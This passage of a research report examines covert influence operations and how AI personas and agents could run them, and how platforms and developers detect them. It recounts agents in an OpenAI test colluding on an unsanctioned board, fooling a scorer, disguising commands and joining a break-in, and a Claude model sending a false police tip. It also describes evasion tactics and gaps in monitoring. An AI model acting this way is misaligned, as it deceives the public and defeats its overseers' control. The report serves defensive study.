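The operation's one real success, the leak of British-American trade documents, also led to the removal of some of its accounts. In December 2019 Reddit acted on information from Graphika and banned 61 accounts, 12 of which had helped to amplify the leak. *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, 2019) used the accounts to identify 44 stories, some dating back to October 2016. Some of this activity had therefore gone unexposed for about three years, until the operators published documents that many people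 wanted to investigate.

### The trade-off between secrecy and reach

Secondary Infektion came to rely on throwaway accounts, but between 2014 and 2016 it also ran a group of longer-lived personas, which Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas* describes. One of them, the Blue Man, wrote at least 226 posts on six platforms in a mocking, foul-mouthed style, and readers replied to him. Other personas, such as a supposed Swedish immigrant to the United States, sometimes got stories into Russian-language media. These results were modest, but better than most of what the operation achieved later.

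The longer-lived accounts also provided more evidence about their operators, because a single tweet cannot show a posting schedule. Four of the Twitter personas posted mostly from Monday to Friday, during regular hours that would have been odd for people living in America or Central Europe but matched a morning shift in Moscow.

The operators abandoned most of the personas in mid-2016. Graphika does not know why, but suggests that they may have decided the extra readers were not worth the risk of detection. The articles that Aleksejeva and colleagues later studied typically got a few dozen or a few hundred views. The main exception was a racist story about immigrants in Germany, which spread after a local anti-immigrant outlet with its own readers included it in a longer article. People shared that article more than 3,500 times.

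This suggests a trade-off between secrecy and reach. People follow an account because of what it has posted before, and investigators can study the same posts. An operator who deletes those posts, or never builds up a history, leaves investigators with little to study but also gives people little reason to follow the account.

It's hard to judge from Secondary Infektion how large the trade-off is, because its posts had other faults. The writing was full of mistakes except in Russian, and users on several forums mocked the stories or called the posters Russian trolls. The posts might have failed even if they had come from long-lived accounts. The trade-off also affects some operations less than others. The trade documents spread widely because they were apparently genuine, and Dark Clark, a slow operation that hired real researchers, reached further than any other operation in OpenAI's record.

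The operators may also have been posting to meet production quotas, as Nimmo and colleagues suggest, rather than waiting for an audience. In that case, they kept posting because they were paid to, not as part of a patient strategy. It is hard to tell from outside whether a campaign's managers accept slow results or never check them.

### Cheaper personas

Before language models, an operator who wanted a convincing long-lived persona needed a person to write as that character for years, remember what it had said and answer strangers in its voice. A model can now do much of this work cheaply, so an operation could keep hundreds of accounts active while it waited for them to gain followers.

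An influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 was an early attempt at a careful, patient campaign. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operators ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each presenting its own political views. They used Claude to write posts and to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. No post went viral. The operators preferred sustained engagement and promoted moderate opinions that would not look out of place.

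The Hacker News (2025) adds that the service ran at least four campaigns for clients with interests in different countries. The service kept a structured record of each persona's traits, past activity and themes so that the character stayed consistent across platforms. It also instructed accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if another user accused them of being bots. These replies were a way to deflect ordinary users' suspicions, which are one of the few defences against a believable persona.

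The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but the number of people who noticed may have been much smaller. An account can like a stranger's post without the stranger noticing, and Anthropic does not say how many people replied or changed their minds. For 100 accounts, interacting with 20,000 real ones would take only 200 contacts each.

Keeping personas active also multiplies the opportunities for a slip. If 100 accounts each take ten actions a day, they take 365,000 in a year, and the operators need a slip rate of about 1 in 530,000 to have an even chance of making no slips. For the 2,500 posts that investigators have attributed to Secondary Infektion, a rate of 1 in 3,600 would have been enough. A language model reduces the work each action takes, but an operation that uses one to take 146 times as many actions needs a slip rate 146 times lower to have the same chance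 of avoiding a slip.

Models can help with that too, by checking posts for errors or varying when accounts publish. But an operator who uses a commercial model for all of this exposes the whole network to the developer. Anthropic says it found the service with classifiers that detect harmful requests and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns of misuse. The operators had asked Claude how each persona should respond to other people's posts, so Anthropic's records contained evidence of the work that made the accounts convincing on X.

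Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence cases, several of which used tools to maintain personas. Members of one network, which supported an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared an AI agent whose memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. A Turkish company sold a platform that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts for political campaigns in Malaysia. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before putting them to use, and regularly changed their internet addresses.

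But the buyers of cheap personas did not necessarily want to wait. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views to give a politician's posts, and one request was for a million. Such views might impress a client, but they also create an obvious burst of activity. Anthropic saw no sign that the campaign had reached real communities.

A French advertising agency was just as impatient with its automated network of fake local news sites. It registered about 70 sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all together. More than 250 X accounts, most of them opened in June and July, commented on the articles. On 11 September, Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators could have spread the articles over a few days with almost no extra effort.

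### An institute that waited

The International Burke Institute comes closer to a patient campaign. Its operators registered the website in February 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October. OpenAI's sample of the institute's articles starts in September, so the archive may have missed the first few, or the operators may have backdated them.

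The operators may have left the site empty on purpose, because a domain several months old looks less suspicious than one registered last week, and waiting costs only the registration fee. They may equally have needed the time to copy articles and design their "sovereignty index", a ranking of countries that flattered Russia. Neither OpenAI nor Quiroz-Gutierrez has evidence of their reasons.

The institute's accounts had few subscribers, and its posts typically got few views. But one operator also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and OpenAI says the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If all twelve were that size, they had 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, though some people may have followed several channels and some followers may have been fake. Some of the channels occasionally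 promoted the institute. The operators thus had a credible-looking source and a separate audience, and could have promoted the source to that audience much more than they did.

OpenAI considered this structure more significant than the audience it had reached so far because the operators could have expanded it, although most small websites with plans to grow stay small. Still, the Breakout Scale does not measure preparation, so an operation that spends two years building assets can get the same rating as one that fails for two years.

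The institute rejects the accusation and says that other people's use of its name or publications does not prove that it works with them. After OpenAI's report, whoever runs the website corrected the byline of one copied article, replacing a food scientist falsely named as the author with one of the real authors.

### How long each operation lasted

The time before discovery varies widely among these cases, and for one of them there is no public starting date:

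| Operation | First known activity | Discovery | Time undiscovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary Infektion | January 2014 | May 2019 | 5 years 4 months |
| Influence-for-hire service | Not stated | By April 2025 | Unknown |
| French agency's news sites | Mid-2025 | September 2025 | A few months at most |
| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | By July 2026 | Up to 17 months |

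The Burke Institute's figure falls to about nine months if counted from October 2025, when the archived site first had content. Discovery came no later than 17 July 2026, because OpenAI describes how the website looked that day. The influence-for-hire service may be older than Anthropic's report suggests, because it may be the operation that OpenAI linked to the actor behind A2Z. If so, its operators had been active since at least June 2024, when OpenAI banned them from ChatGPT.

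Graphika mentions a longer case than any of these, an Iranian network that operated sporadically from 2011 until Facebook exposed it in 2020.

One can read these cases as evidence that defenders find patient operations. Facebook found Secondary Infektion despite its strict precautions. Anthropic found the influence-for-hire service even though it avoided attention, and OpenAI found the Burke Institute even though its audience was small. Nobody has said that a posted refusal or a similar blunder led to any of the three discoveries, so defenders may well have ways to catch operations that avoid the crudest mistakes.

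The other reading is that defenders find some patient operations, including these. The cases can't strictly establish more than that, and there is reason for caution because the investigations of the two recent ones both began with the operators' use of a commercial AI model. Neither case shows that a platform would have noticed the personas or the institute if the operators had used a model of their own. Facebook did find Secondary Infektion without a developer's help, but only after more than five years.

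Even if defenders eventually find every patient operation, many could be running undiscovered at any one time. If operations start at a steady rate, the average number undiscovered equals the number that start each year multiplied by the average number of years before discovery. If two start every year and each takes as long to find as Secondary Infektion did, the average will be about 11. If each takes nine months, it will be one or two. We can't tell from the published cases which figure is closer, because the operations that take longest to find are the least likely to have been published yet.

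## Campaigns with no human operator

People ran all of these operations, even the patient ones. They kept office hours, expected wages and wrote to their managers, and investigators learned much of what they know from these habits. If AI systems did the work instead, defenders would have to rely on whatever evidence remained.

### Tools, automated campaigns and non-human campaigns

An AI system can play quite different parts in an influence operation:

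- Tool: people run the campaign and use AI for particular jobs. The operators of Bogus Bylines did this when they had ChatGPT polish their fake journalists' articles.
- Automated campaign: a person or organisation sets the goal, and AI agents do most of the work. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as opening an account, reading replies and answering them.
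- Non-human campaign: an AI system plans and runs the campaign for its own ends, with no human operator. "Ends" need not mean feelings or desires. It is enough that the system keeps working towards something nobody asked for.

In most of the published cases, people used AI as a tool. A few operations were partly automated, such as the influence-for-hire service that used Claude to choose which posts its accounts should like or answer. But people still chose the clients and the messages, and Anthropic traced all nine influence cases in its September 2026 report to human actors. Automation has gone further in hacking. The same report describes agents that attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision, although people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

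Nobody has publicly documented an influence campaign with no human operator. The closest evidence is from simulations, where Anthropic has seen models go against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker.

The absence of known campaigns without a human operator is even weaker evidence than the absence of known capable campaigns, because to recognise one, investigators must establish who or what ran it as well as detect it. A platform that found a thousand fake accounts run by an AI system would probably assume that a person was behind them. OpenAI could not say where Corrupt Comment or Tort Report came from. Nothing suggests that either lacked a human operator, but the cases show that an investigation can end without identifying anyone.

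It can also be hard to say whose campaign it is. Suppose a company tells an agent to improve its reputation, and the agent invents 200 satisfied customers. The company chose the goal but not the deception, and it may never find out.

### Which traces would remain

The table compares the evidence that known operations left with what a campaign with no human operator would probably leave. An automated campaign falls between the two, because at least one person can still boast about it or leak it.

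| Evidence | Known operations | Non-human campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to superiors | Revealed much of Dark Clark | No superior, but agents may leave notes for each other |
| Office hours | Matched a Moscow shift in Secondary Infektion | None, though agents stop when their computers do |
| Language of the prompts | Pointed to Russia or China | Probably uninformative |
| Slips | Came from hurried or careless staff | Less fatigue, but software can repeat an error many times |
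| Leaks and defectors | Exposed GoLaxy's plans | None, unless the campaign involves people |
| Payments | Exposed Tenet Media | Remain if the campaign buys anything |
| Accounts and connections | Linked accounts to each other or to bulk suppliers | Remain |
| Coordination signals | Linked accounts that behaved alike | Remain, and may be stronger |
| Suspicious readers | Complained about bots on Telegram | Remain if the campaign has readers |
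| AI developer's records | Showed prompts and drafts | Could show almost everything, or nothing |

Most of the evidence that investigators would lose if a campaign had no human operator comes from people. The loss would hurt attribution more than detection, since investigators often used office hours and reports to managers to work out who was behind accounts they had already found. However, payroll records and defectors can expose an operation that nobody has noticed.

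A campaign with no human operator would still need accounts, internet connections and computing power for as long as it ran. The AI running it would have to buy these, steal them or use what somebody had given it. Theft is realistic, given that Anthropic describes human hackers who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An AI that did the same would leave prompts in the AI developer's records, but under an innocent customer's name. It would also run up charges that the customer might notice.

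An AI system running a campaign might also need human helpers, perhaps to pass an identity check or attend a meeting. They would be potential witnesses, but they might not realise they were working for an AI system. Dark Clark's researchers took orders and wages from an invented woman and apparently never realised she was not real.

Agents could also respond to detection faster than staff do. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. An influence campaign could similarly track which of its accounts survived and change the rest. It would probably learn more slowly, because hackers can often test malware before using it, but a campaign has to use an account, and risk losing it, to find out whether a platform will detect it.

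### Copies with the same flaws

Copies of one model, given similar instructions, may behave alike in most ways, whereas each person on a human team has their own habits. A flaw that exposes one model-run account could therefore expose all of them.

Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts, each with a telltale flaw, and investigators have a 1% chance per year of noticing the flaw in any given account. Within a year, they have about a 63% chance of noticing at least one. If a different person runs each account, the flaws differ, so noticing one exposes only that account. If copies of one model run all the accounts, they share the same flaw, and investigators can search for it to find the other 99.

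But using copies of one model can also protect a campaign. Suppose each person or model has a 1% chance of having a serious flaw that could lead investigators to the group. Among 100 people, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such a flaw. Among 100 copies of one model, the chance is only 1%, because they are all the same. Using copies therefore exposes more of a campaign when it is discovered, but doesn't necessarily make discovery more likely.

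In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) proposes looking for accounts that are too consistent. He assigned eight political personas to four small models that can run on ordinary computers, and had them reply to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView. The models answered either the original post or the comment that had changed the poster's mind. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so the posted refusals that exposed fox8 would not have occurred.

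One of the four models, Qwen3, then scored how well every reply, including its own, matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Political alignment also varied little between topics, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the average score for a typical persona. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, the share of replies from far-left and far-right personas that counted as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

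Olejnik argues that this stability makes personas useful to a campaign but could also expose them. An account that keeps the same stance and rhetoric in very different conversations may be automated. He suggests that investigators talk to suspicious accounts, for example by asking about the same biographical details in different threads or rephrasing a question to see whether the answer changes.

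Excessive consistency has been proposed as a clue but not tested as a detector. Olejnik had no human replies for comparison, and many real people also repeat the same views whatever the subject. The models received the persona's description again for each reply, so the results don't show whether a persona would stay consistent through months of conversation. If excessive consistency became a reliable clue, an operator or an agent could easily add some doubt and an occasional change of mind.

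The experiment also shows a flaw that copies of a model can share. The four models played their personas about equally well but differed a lot in how often they kept to a target of about 300 characters. When answering original posts, Gemini Nano came within 20% of the target in 25% of its replies, and Qwen3 in only 3%. A hundred accounts run by Qwen3 would probably all have had the same trouble with length. A program that checked each reply's length would easily fix this, but only if a person or an agent had noticed the problem.

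A model's writing habits are also a poor clue to a campaign if ordinary users write with the same model. Habits that come from the campaign's own instructions would be more useful. In some of its 2026 cases, Anthropic found files of political doctrine that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A developer can search its records for such a file, but a platform sees only the resulting posts.

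### How agents coordinate

Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* about AI swarms, citing research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than ones written by people. That would make readers' suspicions less useful. Olejnik objected that their paper was a conceptual model of the risk, with no system design or measurements.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network resembling X in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using 50 agents that all ran on Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate's side.

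The researchers varied how much the ten campaign agents knew. In the simplest version, the agents shared a goal but did not know who else was working towards it. In another, they also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised version, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a shared strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

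| | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise how little the agents needed to cooperate. Knowing their teammates' names made them coordinate almost as closely as discussing strategy did. The goal-only version is more interesting for defenders. Those agents did not know they had teammates, but their posts were nearly as similar as in the other versions, and 82% of their reshares went to each other, compared with about 18% if they had chosen accounts at random.

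Agents can therefore leave coordination signals without exchanging messages. A platform could detect these signals by comparing accounts, even though an investigator would have no messages to intercept. The shared model can't explain all of the similarity, since the ordinary agents used the same model. Most of the similarity probably came from the shared goal and instructions.

However, nobody had told the campaign agents to avoid detection, and the simulation had no detector, so they had no reason to vary their wording or avoid repeating the hashtag. The quiet, paraphrased campaigns in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's tests were much harder to find. The simulation also had only ten campaign agents, so nearly all of them could easily interact with each other, as Orlando and colleagues acknowledge. A campaign with 10,000 agents might be much less tightly connected.

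Although the paper describes its agents as working without human guidance, the researchers chose the candidate, the hashtag and the goal. They therefore simulated a campaign that people set up and AI agents carried out. A campaign started by an AI system might coordinate in the same way, but the simulation can't show whether an AI system would start one.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Two real incidents provide limited evidence about how people notice AI systems doing things that nobody sanctioned. Neither was a persuasion campaign.

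In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they worked together to find ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

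The agents organised themselves without a human plan. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others took risks with their own tasks so that the group could learn. They also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A human conspiracy of that size would have had to worry about informers, but these agents were inclined to help their peers. An agent that knows about a covert campaign may therefore be less likely to expose it than an unhappy employee.

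Agents may also need to write things down. Those using the message board left a detailed record of their plans because they had to share them, even though nobody had asked for reports. An investigator with access to such a board would learn at least as much from it as from an operator's reports to a manager.

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the events because OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and shared more than a thousand of them. The transcripts were not fully reliable, because in about 7% of those evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, so it does not establish how well the company could have noticed the board.

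In the other incident, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it submitted a single form on a Philadelphia police website, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

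The spam label kept a false tip from reaching detectives, but nobody in Philadelphia knew that an AI model had sent it. Reddit's filters had similarly hidden most of the Zurich researchers' accounts without revealing the experiment. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had found of this and similar behaviour had minimal real-world impact. A single tip is also much harder to recognise than a campaign because there is nothing to compare it with. But the incident shows that the receiving organisation may depend on the developer to explain what happened.

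### When the developer's records are missing or unread

A developer can see much more of a campaign run by agents on its service than of one in which people use a chatbot. Anthropic says it cannot see the influence operations people run with Claude once those operations go live. When an agent does the posting itself, the developer's records can include the agent's plan and reasoning and every account it uses. A campaign with no human operator has no staff or managers to question, so those records might be the only explanation of its purpose.

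The developer loses all this if the model runs on somebody else's computers, as some human operators' local models already do. Olejnik generated and graded his 11,520 replies on his own machines, so no developer could have read them. A company that rents out computers might notice heavy use or an unpaid bill, but would not normally read the text. Platforms and their users would then have to do most of the detection.

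A developer may also have the records but not examine them, particularly when the agents are its own. Threat reports mostly describe customers, whose accounts a developer can investigate and ban, but an agent in an internal test has no customer behind it. Such an agent may also be more capable than publicly available models. Some of the agents on the message board, for example, were running on an unreleased OpenAI model.

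A developer can miss incidents even when it searches its own records for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January, evidence of which had been in its records for about seven months.

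Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Covert persuasion would be harder to search for because it has no equally simple sign. A model that drafts political comments may be doing what someone asked. If an automated reviewer wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary transcripts, a search of 481 million transcripts would produce about 48,000 false alarms for people to review.

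Developers can also monitor agents as they work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This might stop an agent from reaching a social media site it was not supposed to use. It would do less to stop an agent whose job included posting there, since that agent could begin a campaign without escaping its environment or gaining unexpected access.
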